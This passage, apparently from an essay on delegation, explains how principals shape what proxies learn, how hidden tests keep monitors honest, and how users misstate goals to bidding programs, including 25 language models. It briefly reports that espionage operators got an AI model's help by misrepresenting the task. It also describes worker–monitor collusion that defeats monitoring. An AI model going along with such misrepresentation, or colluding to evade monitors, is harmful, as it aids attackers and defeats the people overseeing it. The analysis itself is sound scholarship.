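She loses nothing by giving instructions without descriptions. Suppose the driver would accept whether she said "it's flour" or "it's sugar". If she says "take it" in both cases instead, he will still accept, because accepting was his best choice in each. This is a form of the *revelation principle*, which lets economists look for the best instructions without examining every possible conversation. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare stress that the principle depends on commitment and fails if the parties can renegotiate.

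Getting a proxy to obey is harder when instructions arrive in stages. In *Information design in multi-stage games*, players who have obeyed so far and expect the others to obey must still want to obey at every stage. A courier who gets one address at a time may set out willingly but stop at the third if he can guess by then where the parcel is going.

### How much a principal can gain by saying less

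In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much someone can gain by controlling what a fully rational listener learns. In their example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor whose investigations always uncovered the truth would win 30 per cent of his cases. He does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts everyone it incriminates. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

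The same method works on the hidden-harm example, where 60 per cent of tasks would harm the proxy by 30 and only the principal knows which. Suppose she commits to a rule before she sees the task. She will offer a bonus of 40 and say "accept" on every safe task and on a share *x* of the harmful ones, and she will do the other harmful tasks herself.

The proxy knows the rule but not the task. Accepting brings him 12 if the task is safe and −18 if it is harmful, while refusing brings him nothing. The obedience constraint is therefore

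0.4 × 12 − 0.6*x* × 18 ≥ 0, which means *x* ≤ 4.8/10.8 = 4/9.

If she sets *x* at 4/9, she says "accept" on 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/9 = 2/3 of all tasks. The harmful ones among them make up 0.6 × 4/9 = 4/15 of all tasks, and 4/15 divided by 2/3 is 0.4. His suspicion after "accept" is therefore exactly 0.4, the highest level at which a bonus of 40 is enough. She gets 48 from two thirds of tasks and 40 from the rest, for an average of

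2/3 × 48 + 1/3 × 40 = 45.3.

| What she tells him | Bonus | Share of tasks he does | Principal's average | Proxy's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing he can rely on | 47.5 | all | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| The truth about every task | 40 | 40% | 43.2 | 4.8 | 48 |
| "Accept", following the rule | 40 | 67% | 45.3 | 0 | 45.3 |

Compared with telling him the truth, she gains 2.1 and he loses 4.8. Their total falls because he now does some harmful tasks that would each have produced 10 more for the two of them if she had done them herself.

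She can't do better by choosing other words. Her payoff is 48 if his suspicion is 0.4 or less, then falls steadily to 40 at a suspicion of two thirds and stays there. Whatever she says, a rational proxy's suspicion must average 0.6 over all tasks, because 60% of them are harmful. Her messages can only make it lower on some tasks and higher on others. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method is to graph her payoff against his suspicion and find the highest payoff that a straight line between two points on the graph can reach at 0.6. The best line here runs from 48 at a suspicion of 0.4 to 40 at a suspicion of 1. At 0.6 it reaches 45.3, which is the highest average payoff she can get.

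At one end of the line, she keeps only harmful tasks for herself, because he would gladly do the safe ones. At the other, he accepts but is exactly indifferent, because otherwise a better rule could have him accept a few more harmful tasks. In practice she should stop slightly short of this point. If she says "accept" on 40 per cent of harmful tasks instead of 44, she gives up only 0.2 on average, and he has a positive reason to obey.

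If no more than 40 per cent of tasks were harmful, she should say nothing, since he would already accept every task for 40.

### Keeping to the rule

Once the principal sees that a task is harmful, she would rather break the rule, because she gets 48 by saying "accept" and only 40 by doing the task herself. If the proxy expects her to break it every time, he learns no more from "accept" than he did from "it's safe", and she is back to averaging 42.

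An auditor could hold her to the rule by checking every task, including those she keeps, and publishing any breach. If proxies refused all her offers after a breach, she would lose 5.3 in each later period, so she would keep to the rule if her discount factor were at least 8/(8 + 5.3) = 0.6. The rule is easier to sustain than complete honesty, which had a threshold of 0.71, because she has more to lose.

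This rule is much harder to sustain without an auditor. If a principal has promised never to delegate a harmful task, proxies can tell from a single one that she broke her promise, but this rule allows four in ten tasks to be harmful. If she says "accept" every time, six in ten will be harmful on average. But even if she follows the rule, there is about a one in six chance that at least six of the first ten will be harmful. Proxies would have to pool a long record before they could accuse her of breaking it.

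Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings where commitment is plausible. American prosecutors must by law disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and apply it to everyone. Leading medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, so the design is hard to change later.

The last example suggests that the principal can escape the temptation by not learning too much. Suppose she doesn't yet know which tasks are harmful, and can order an inspection that passes every safe task and 4/9 of the harmful ones. If she delegates only tasks that pass, the proxy's suspicion and her own are both 0.4. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a principal who has chosen the best inspection never wants to find out more after seeing the result. She doesn't have to promise to show the proxy the result,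 either. They find that the outcome is the same if she can hide results but can't forge them, provided the proxy knows which inspection she ordered, because he will treat a missing report as a failure.

Even if a principal can't commit in any of these ways, she knows from the calculation that no other way of talking to the proxy can bring her more than 45.3.

### A proxy who learns from experience

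Few proxies calculate like this, and many don't know how often tasks are harmful. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) instead considers a proxy who learns over many rounds and a principal who can't commit to anything. In each round, the proxy uses his past results to decide how to respond to each possible message. The principal then chooses how to pick her message, so she can exploit the responses she expects.

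A proxy learns with *no regret* if, over a long run, no fixed way of responding to the principal's messages would have given him a noticeably higher average payoff. Against any such proxy, the principal can use one rule throughout and get almost as much as she could by committing to the best rule. In the hidden-harm example with a bonus of 40, she would average almost 45.3. She doesn't need an auditor, because the proxy learns from his own results rather than relying on her promises.

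This may take him a long time. With the learning methods Lin and Chen consider, the bound on her shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many rounds.

She would not get a larger share of harmful tasks done by gaining his trust and then abusing it. Suppose she gives him 300 safe tasks, each worth 12 to him, and after that only harmful ones, each losing him 18. If he keeps accepting until his average payoff falls to zero, he will do 200 harmful tasks before he stops, since 300 × 12 = 200 × 18. That is two harmful tasks for every three safe ones, the same proportion as under the rule.

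The trick can benefit the principal when the proxy has more than two options. Lin and Chen give an example in which he favours the action that has worked best on average so far, and the principal does significantly better than any commitment would allow. He could not have done much better by sticking to any single action, but he could have gained by replacing one of his actions with another every time he chose it. A proxy who learns with *no swap regret* eventually stops missing such opportunities. The principal can then gain almost nothing by changing her rule, even if she knows exactly how he learns.

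These results assume that the proxy has no private information. He also has to feel the harm soon enough to learn from it.

### Private instructions to several proxies

A principal with several proxies can also keep each from knowing what she told the others. Suppose two salesmen work for her, and each can stay in his own district or poach customers from the other's. If both stay, each earns 6. If only one poaches, he earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both poach, a price war leaves them with nothing. She wants to maximize their combined earnings, but she can't just tell both to stay, because each would then gain by poaching.

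Instead, she picks one of three plans at random: both stay, only the first poaches, or only the second poaches. She privately tells each man only his own part. A man who hears "poach" knows that the other is staying, so he obeys and earns 7 instead of 6. A man who hears "stay" thinks the other is equally likely to stay or poach. He earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by staying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by poaching, so he obeys too. Across the three plans, each man earns 5 on average.

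Economists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. It works only because neither man can fully infer the other's instructions from his own. If a man told to stay learned that the other had also heard "stay", he would poach. If both heard every instruction, they could earn at most 9.3 together in equilibrium, compared with 10 when each hears only his own. She also has to order some poaching she would rather avoid, because a man told to stay will obey only if poaching risks a price war.

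### Secret tests

A principal who hires a monitor to watch her proxy may not be able to tell whether the monitor is watching. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for doing his job. The working-paper version, Rahman (2010), begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will make that report without looking. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count the money.

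Ann can solve this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others she pays him only if he doesn't. He has to count the money to know which report will earn him his wage.

Tests can be rare if the reward for catching one is large. Suppose a check costs the monitor 1, and one check in ten is a test. Ann pays him 10 for catching a test and 10/9 for correctly reporting that all is well. If he checks, he earns an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10/9 = 2, which leaves 1 after the cost of the check. If he doesn't check and always gives the same report, he also earns an average of 1, whichever report he chooses. Raising both rewards slightly therefore makes checking worthwhile. With one test in a hundred, the reward for catching it has to be 100, which Ann may be unable to pay.

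The principal in the original example could use such a monitor to avoid paying the proxy a rent. On one task in ten she would secretly tell the proxy to do nothing. On the rest she would pay him 20 if the monitor confirmed his effort. Each test of the monitor costs her 30, because she gets 30 from an idle proxy instead of 60 from a working one. She would average 57 before paying the monitor, compared with 48 when she pays the bonus. A monitor whose checks cost him 3 each would need to earn 6 on average, which would leave her with 51. She could save more by testing the monitor with a harmless instruction to the proxy, and Rahman suggests telling the worker to change the colour of his socks.

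This arrangement doesn't need a second monitor to watch the first. Suppose the monitor finds an easier way to do his job. If the shortcut ever changes the pattern of his reports, the principal can set tests that make it unprofitable. If it never does, the shortcut exposes a lazy worker just as well as the proper method, so she has no reason to object.

Many organisations use secret tests. American airport security projects images of bombs onto inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs, workers who check images are occasionally given some whose quality is already known.

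The contract's main weakness is collusion. If the worker tells the monitor what his instructions were, neither has to make any effort. People may also react less to monitoring than the theory assumes. Innovation Growth Lab summarises a 2002 field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, in which the rate of monitoring varied. Many employees behaved like rational cheaters, but many others didn't respond to the changes. The difference was related to how well employees thought their employer treated them in general.

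### Rewards a proxy can't predict

A proxy who knows exactly how the principal will reward him may *game* the reward by putting his effort where it pays best and neglecting the rest of the job. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who alone knows which he finds easier. His employer wants him to do some of each. If his pay rises in proportion to his measured performance on each task and he knows the rates in advance, the employer can't get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts.

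Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. If both pay 1 an hour, he will spend all ten on the easier one. Now suppose his employer announces that after he finishes, she will toss a coin to decide which task pays 2 an hour and which pays nothing. Five hours on each will earn him 10 for certain, while ten hours on one will earn him 20 or nothing. The average is 10 either way, so if he dislikes risk enough, he will divide his time almost evenly. This employer tells him everything she knows, unlike the firm in Haupt and Hitzig's example, which didn't tell workers that their division decided their bonus.

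The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which part of the syllabus a test would cover, so that they would learn all of it. In 2004 Bevan and Hood proposed making the English health service's assessments of hospitals more random, because hospitals had been gaming its published targets.

A worker who still favours one task faces some risk when pay is uncertain, and wants compensation for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent rule is better if the worker has no private information about his preferences, if he is not risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. The coin toss is better under some other conditions, for instance when he only slightly prefers one task. The coin toss also depends less on commitment than the rule for harmful tasks does. Ederer and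 colleagues find that schemes in which the employer promises less, including one that leaves her discretion after the work is done, encourage balance in much the same way.

### Whether a proxy who knows the odds has been deceived

Suppose a proxy accepts a task under the 4/9 rule, believing there is a 40 per cent chance that it is harmful, and it turns out to be harmful. Although he was wrong about this task, his estimate of the odds was correct, because 40 per cent of the tasks he accepts are harmful.

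By Sobel's definition, the principal deceived the proxy, because he would have known the truth if she had kept the task. She didn't lie, because "accept" doesn't describe the task. If she had followed the same rule but said "safe" instead, a proxy who knew the rule would have drawn the same conclusion, but she would have lied about every harmful task she sent him.

The case against calling this deception is that he knew the rule, she followed it, and his belief was as accurate as his evidence allowed. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient how often a test misses a disease hasn't deceived him if the test misses his.

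The comparison with the doctor fits a principal who relies on a coarse inspection better than one who knows the task is harmful. But the proxy has the same beliefs and suffers the same losses in both cases, so someone who thinks only the second principal wronged him is judging her by what she knew.

The defence also fails if he doesn't know the rule. A proxy who thinks "accept" means "safe" suspects nothing, so he is wrong about the odds as well as the task. Even a proxy who understands the rule may object to it, because it leaves him with nothing on average, and he would have had 4.8 if she had told him the truth.

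## Giving false goals to a software proxy

A rational human proxy considers what his instructions reveal about the task, and he may demand danger money, become suspicious or warn others if he finds that the instructions are false. An ordinary bidding program does none of this, because it treats the figures its user enters as facts. Lying to it is therefore easy, but the user doesn't necessarily benefit.

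Suppose a driver values his time at 20 an hour, and his route planner weighs tolls against the time they save. If he enters 40 instead, it will send him down toll roads that aren't worth the money to him. A false figure can't help him if the planner already finds the best route for any figure and nobody else reacts. But it can help if it corrects a mistake. If the planner counts only half the time that toll roads save, entering 40 gives him the right route. A false figure can also help if his choice of route changes what other drivers do.

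Language models carried out dishonest instructions more readily than people did in the experiments on delegation, but they refuse some tasks, so misstating a task's purpose can get them to do it, much as it can with a person. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that the operators of an espionage campaign had misrepresented the work to the company's model. The simpler programs discussed below refuse nothing and pursue the payoffs their users enter.

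### Programs that learn from each other

Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users whose programs repeatedly play the same game against each other. Each user enters figures about his own payoffs, true or false, and then leaves his program alone. In every round, the programs choose their actions and observe what the others chose. Each program measures its success by the figures it received, but the user's payoff is his average over all rounds according to the true figures. The users are therefore playing a game of their own, in which each chooses what to report. Kolumbus and Nisan call this a *meta-game* and describe it as "manipulation-free" if honest reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium.

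The programs learn by minimising regret, like the proxy in Lin and Chen's model. A program's *regret* after *T* rounds is

(the most it could have earned by repeating one action in all *T* rounds) − (what it earned),

where the other programs' moves stay as they were. If it earned 250 over 100 rounds and one action would have earned 300 against the same moves, its regret is 50, or 0.5 per round. A regret-minimising program brings the figure per round down towards zero. One common method, *multiplicative weights*, gives every action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have done well, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights.

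A user may do better by giving such a program false goals. Given the user's true goals, the program ends up responding well to whatever the other players do, but what they do depends partly on how it plays.

Kolumbus and Nisan show this with a game in which each program has two actions. The payoffs below reproduce their results, with the first user's listed first.

| | Second program plays Left | Second program plays Right |
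|---|---|---|
| First program plays Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| First program plays Bottom | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Bottom is a *dominant* action for the first user, because it gives him 1 more than Top whatever the second program does. If both users are honest, the first program learns to play Bottom, the second learns that Left is the best reply, and the first user gets 2.

Now suppose the first user reports that Top and Left together are worth 5 to him instead of 1. His program then does better with Top against Left and with Bottom against Right. The second program does better with Right against Top and with Left against Bottom, so the two keep chasing each other. Their average behaviour approaches the only equilibrium of the game they have been given, in which each program is indifferent between its two actions. If *q* is the share of rounds in which the second program plays Left, the first program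 is indifferent when

5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), which means *q* = 1/4.

The first program plays Top half the time, because that makes Left and Right equally good for the second.

In true payoffs, the first user starts from the 2 he gets with Bottom and Left. He gains 2 whenever the second program plays Right and loses 1 whenever his own plays Top. His average is therefore

2 + 2 × 3/4 − 1 × 1/2 = 3.

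He makes his program play badly half the time, and earns more because the other program changes its behaviour.

A larger lie earns him more. If he reports a value *c* above 2, his average is 3.5 − 2/(*c* − 1), which approaches 3.5 as *c* grows. But a small lie can hurt him. Reporting 2.2 would earn him only 1.83, and he needs to report more than about 2.33 to do better than he would by being honest. Below 2 the report makes no difference, because Bottom is still the better action in every case.

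The second user can lie too. If he reports that the outcome Top and Left is worth just under 4 to him instead of 3, his program has little reason to prefer Right until the first program almost always plays Top. With both users lying, the programs settle close to Top and Right, where the first user gets 3 and the second gets 4. Both users do better than if both had been honest.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for two-player games in which one player has a dominant action. That player gains by misreporting whenever he would have done better by committing to another action and letting the opponent respond, provided he can misreport enough of his payoffs. He can report payoffs that make the other action dominant, and his program will learn to play it.

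Mutual lying doesn't always end so well. When two firms misreport their costs, both earn less than if they had been honest, like Fershtman and Judd's owners. In another example, the first user wants the two programs' choices to match and the second wants them to differ. The first gets 2 for one kind of match and 1 for the other, and loses 1 when the choices differ. If he reports that both kinds of match are worth 1, his average rises from 1/5 to 1/3. But once both users have chosen their best lies, they get the same averages as if both had been honest, 1/5 for the first and 1/3 for the second.

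The first user's lie works even if nobody else ever sees it. Unlike the outsiders in Katz's analysis of secret contracts, a learning program responds to the moves it observes over many rounds, so the secret report affects it indirectly. The user has to leave the false report in place long enough for the other program to adapt, and he has to know how that program learns. Kolumbus and Nisan show that knowing this isn't always enough. When a game has several patterns of play that would leave both programs without regret, some regret-minimising programs drift between them and their average play never settles.

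### Honest reports in auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding for herself should bid what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so she should bid less than the item is worth to her. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan find that this advice reverses when people bid through learning programs. Users should tell their programs the item's true value to them in a first-price auction, but may gain by exaggerating it in a second-price one.

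Suppose two programs bid repeatedly in second-price auctions, one for a user who values each item at 1 and the other for a user who values it at 0.5. The first program soon learns to bid above 0.5 and always win. Any bid above 0.5 brings it the same profit. The second program now gets nothing whatever it bids, so it never learns to bid the full 0.5, and its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5. In the simulation the winner pays about 0.27 on average, compared with 0.5 if two people had bid their true values.

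This low price makes lying attractive. If both users are honest, one who values the item at 0.4 always loses to one who values it at 0.5. If he instead tells his program that the item is worth 1, he always wins, pays about 0.27 and gains about 0.13 each time. Reporting an even higher value lowers the price further, because the losing program learns to favour higher bids from its few early wins, and a more aggressive opponent leaves it fewer of them.

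The lie is risky if the rival exaggerates as well. If the rival has reported 1, the first user can win by reporting much more, but he then pays at least 0.5 on average for something worth 0.4 to him. Kolumbus and Nisan find that exaggerating helps a user only if the rival's report is below a limit slightly less than twice the user's true value.

In a first-price auction, the programs lower their bids on their own. If the true values are 1 and 0.5, the losing program can gain by bidding higher whenever the winner bids below 0.5, so it pushes the price up, and the winning program learns to bid just over 0.5. For the users, this is like a second-price auction in which everyone bids honestly. The user with a value of 1 would pay the same if he reported 0.6, and would lose the auction if he reported 0.4. A user with a value of 0.4 could win by reporting 1, but he would pay 0.5.

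Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for two programs that seldom choose actions with a poor record, assuming that the average pattern of bids stabilises. The result also depends on there being only one item. In an auction they study with two advertising slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks and winners pay their own bids, one user exaggerates his value as much as he can and the other understates his a little. When the users have the same true value, the seller gets 11 per cent of the total gain and the users keep the rest. If both users are honest, the seller gets 31 per cent.

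### When the program itself is off target

In all these examples, the user gains because another program reacts. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, a preprint by a single author, holds the other programs' behaviour fixed and asks what a user could still gain by misreporting. Write π(*t*) for the action the program takes after report *t*, θ for the truth and *U* for the user's true average payoff. The gain is

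*W* = (the highest *U* that any report can produce) − *U*(π(θ)).

Dube calls *W* the *within-range regret*. Honesty is best exactly when *W* is zero, meaning the honest report produces the best action the user can get from the program. The proof is short, because choosing a report amounts to choosing among the actions that reports can produce. A program that ignores its user also has a *W* of zero, so *W* doesn't measure whether the program is any good.

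The simplest case is a program that bids whatever value its user reports. Suppose an item is worth 200 to the user, and a rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. In a first-price auction, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/300 and earns her (200 − *b*) × *b*/300 on average. Reporting 200 honestly earns her nothing. The best bid is 100, which earns 33.3 on average, so she should report 100. In a second-price auction, the best bid is 200, so she should report honestly. Honesty is therefore best in the second-price auction but not in the first-price one, the opposite of what Kolumbus and Nisan found for learning programs. Whether a user should be honest depends on how the program bids as well as on the auction's rules.

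Constraints can have the same effect. Suppose a better program bids half the reported value, which is ideal in the first-price example, but somebody then caps its bids at 40 per cent of the reported value. If she reports her true value of 200, the program now bids 80. She can restore the bid to 100 by reporting 250. The table compares this rule with two others applied to the same program.

| Rule | Bid after an honest report of 200 | Her average payoff | Best payoff any report can bring | Gain from misreporting |
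|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| At most 40 per cent of the reported value | 80 | 32.0 | 33.3, by reporting 250 | 1.3 |
| Only 40 per cent of any amount above 40 counts | 64 | 29.0 | 33.3, by reporting 380 | 4.3 |
| Never more than 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 0 |

Dube draws a three-way conflict from this. If there is a single best action, no constraint can do all of the following:

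- move the program's response to an honest report away from that action;
- leave honesty as the user's best policy;
- keep that action available through some other report.

The user gains by lying when an honest report no longer produces the best action but another report does. Under the 40 per cent rule, she can still get the ideal bid of 100 by misreporting, so she has a reason to lie. The fixed limit of 40 removes that reason because no report can produce a bid of 100, but it leaves her 12 worse off. The designer of a limit has to accept either some exaggeration or some lost opportunities.

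### Twenty-five language models as bidders

Dube tested this with 25 language models from five companies, using the first-price auction above and true values from 100 to 300. Dube instructed each model to maximise its client's expected surplus, imposed the limit in the third row of the table on the models' bids without telling them, and then tried 25 different reported values on each model.

With every model, the client would have earned more by exaggerating the value. Seventeen of the models always bid half the reported value, capped at 300, the rival's highest possible bid. With these models, the client's best report was on average 1.76 times the true value and earned 5.79 more than an honest one, about 15 per cent of the 37.5 that an ideal bid would have earned. The gain was smaller with some models, as low as 2.24, mainly because they bid less accurately.

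Any program that bids half the reported value will produce a gain of 5.79 under this limit, so the test mainly shows that many language models can work out the right bid. It had no human users, so it doesn't show whether people would discover the profitable lie. It also doesn't show that commercial bidding programs have limits like Dube's.

A second-price version with five of the models isolates the effect of the limit better, because honesty would be the best strategy without it. Clients still gained by exaggerating, on average by a factor of 1.54. When Dube replaced the limit with a fixed maximum of 40 in the original auction, clients gained nothing by exaggerating with any of the 25 models, but they lost an average of 16.2.

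A user could also tell the program about the limit instead of lying about her value. Dube tried this with five models. Two adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected so badly that an honest client lost more than before. When Dube gave the models a short menu of permitted bids that included the ideal one, four of the five chose it. The fifth, GPT-4o, usually chose three quarters of the value, which is too high. The success of telling the truth about a constraint therefore depends on whether the program can calculate the right bid.

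### What the formula leaves out

Dube presents the reversal between first-price and second-price auctions as a special case of the theorem. Kolumbus and Nisan's game with Top and Bottom shows why this claim needs care. If both users are honest, the second program plays Left. If it stayed at Left whatever the first user reported, he would get 2 from Bottom and 1 from Top. No report could then do better than an honest one, so *W* is zero and the theorem predicts no gain from lying. In the actual game, he gains at least 1 by reporting 5 or more, because the second program doesn't stay at Left.

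The same holds in the second-price auction. When the users with values of 0.4 and 0.5 are both honest, the higher-value user's program bids between 0.4 and 0.5. The lower-value user would lose money by beating those bids. He profits from exaggerating his value only because the rival's program then stops winning and its bids drift down.

The theorem can cover these cases if an "action" means a program's behaviour over the whole series of rounds, including the responses it provokes. The gain from lying is then still the difference between the best result a report can produce and the result of an honest one. But this means little more than that the user gains if some lie leads to a better result, and finding that result still requires Kolumbus and Nisan's analysis. Dube concedes that the identity "generalizes and renames" their reversal, and claims nothing more for it.

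Dube also gives an example of a constraint that hurts both users, although it looks harmless to each of them. Each user gets 4 if both programs choose a joint project. A program that works alone gets 3, and one that chooses the joint project by itself gets nothing. After honest reports both programs work alone, and neither user would want to switch unilaterally. A rule that forbids the joint project therefore makes neither user worse off if the other's choice stays fixed. But it removes the better equilibrium, where both programs choose the project, and cuts the most the users can get together from 8 to 6.

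A user considering a false report can ask whether it would still help if everyone else kept doing what they do now. If it would, the lie makes up for a flaw in her program, and a better program would make it unnecessary. If it helps only because others will react, improving her program won't remove the temptation to lie.

### Advertisers and their bidding programs

Online advertising is the main practical case. An advertiser now gives a program a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible, and a constraint, such as a minimum return on what she spends. The program then sets the bid for each search term. The company that sells the advertising often supplies the program.

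*Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (2020) already addressed the incentive to misreport. An advertiser may gain by misstating her constraint, but working out the best false figure takes time and effort. The paper proposes that a platform make the truth her best report whatever other advertisers do. Because the platform can't force her to use its program, the paper also adds a participation constraint, which requires that an honest report never cause her a loss.

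Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, ask whether standard auctions meet a strict condition for honest reporting. Every equilibrium the programs could reach after an honest report must be at least as good for the advertiser as every equilibrium they could reach after a false one. According to Dube's summary, both first-price and second-price auctions fail this test. Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that advertisers have less reason to misreport when competition is strong for every search.

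An example shows why the test is hard to pass. Advertisers A and B compete for two placements in second-price auctions. Each wants to win as much value as possible without spending more in total than the value it wins. Each advertiser's program sets its bids by multiplying all its values by a single number.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| First placement | 4 | 10 |
| Second placement | 10 | 6 |

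In one equilibrium, A's program bids A's exact values and B's program bids 1.7 times B's values. B bids 17 and 10.2, wins both placements, and pays 14 for what it values at 16. A would have to pay 10.2 for a placement it values at 10, so it gets nothing.

But if A's program multiplies by 1.5 and B's program bids its exact values, B wins the first placement and A the second, and each pays 6 for a value of 10. B can't afford both placements, because they would cost it 21. A can't afford both either, because they would cost it 16 for a value of 14. This is also an equilibrium, although nobody has changed a report.

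This auction fails the test because A might get 0 after an honest report and 10 after a false one. But A might also get 10 after an honest report, so a better comparison has to specify which equilibrium A expects. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) proposes one definition for cautious advertisers, who compare the worst result of each report, and another for optimistic advertisers, who compare the best. Neither type would gain by lying in A's position, because the worst result is 0 whatever A reports, and A can't win both placements without breaking its true spending limit.

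### False goals that help every principal

So far, each user has lied to his own program for his own benefit, but users can also agree to give their programs false figures. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied principals who change their delegates' payoffs so that every principal does at least as well as before, whatever the delegates would otherwise have done. They call this a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and this kind is safe because the principals don't have to predict which equilibrium their delegates will reach.

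Suppose two firms send programs to claim the same site. Each program can claim it or yield, and if both claim it, the firms go to court and lose 10 each.

| | Firm B's program claims | Firm B's program yields |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's program claims | −10, −10 | 4, 0 |
| Firm A's program yields | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

This game has several equilibria. In one, each program claims with probability 1/6, and each firm gets 1.67 on average.

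The firms now sign an agreement to share the site if both programs claim it, so each would get 1 instead of −10. If they enter the new figure into their programs, claiming becomes the better action whatever the other program does. Both programs will claim every time, and each firm will get only 1.

The firms do better if they keep the agreement but let the programs go on treating a clash as a loss of 10, because the true figure would remove the programs' reason to avoid one. The programs then act as before, but a clash now does little harm to the firms. In the equilibrium with random claims, each firm's average rises to 1.97. If one program would always have yielded to the other, no clash occurs and neither firm loses anything.

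*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes the comparison precise with *outcome correspondences*, which describe what would happen in one game given what would have happened in another. A new game is a safe Pareto improvement if every outcome of the old one corresponds to something at least as good for all the principals, and at least one corresponds to something strictly better. One assumption is that delegates play two games in the same way if the games differ only in their labels and contain no action that is always worse than another. This is plausible for two copies of a program that calculates from the figures it receives. It would fail in the example if the programs learned from the firms' actual results, because those results would show that clashes had become less damaging.

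Each firm also has a reason to cheat. If A secretly enters the true figure for a clash, its program will always claim. If B's program adapts, it will learn to yield, and A will get 4. The firms therefore need a way to check each other's figures or to bind themselves, as with any other commitment.

Many changes that look attractive don't qualify. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) compares a game of Chicken, which has the same structure as the contest for the site, with a game that pays each player $5. The better game depends on how the players would have played Chicken. A change can also raise the players' total payoff and still leave one of them worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, model two parties who choose software to bargain for them, one of whom can add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium each gets 3.90. Banning the tool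 raises their total from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party who would have used it gets only 3.85.

Principals can sometimes get a safe improvement without false figures. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first compute what they would have done by default. If the result would be wasteful and the other program has a compatible procedure, both switch to an outcome that is better for each side. The two firms would build the agreement to share the site into their programs, and the part that decides whether to claim would still decide as if a clash would end in court.
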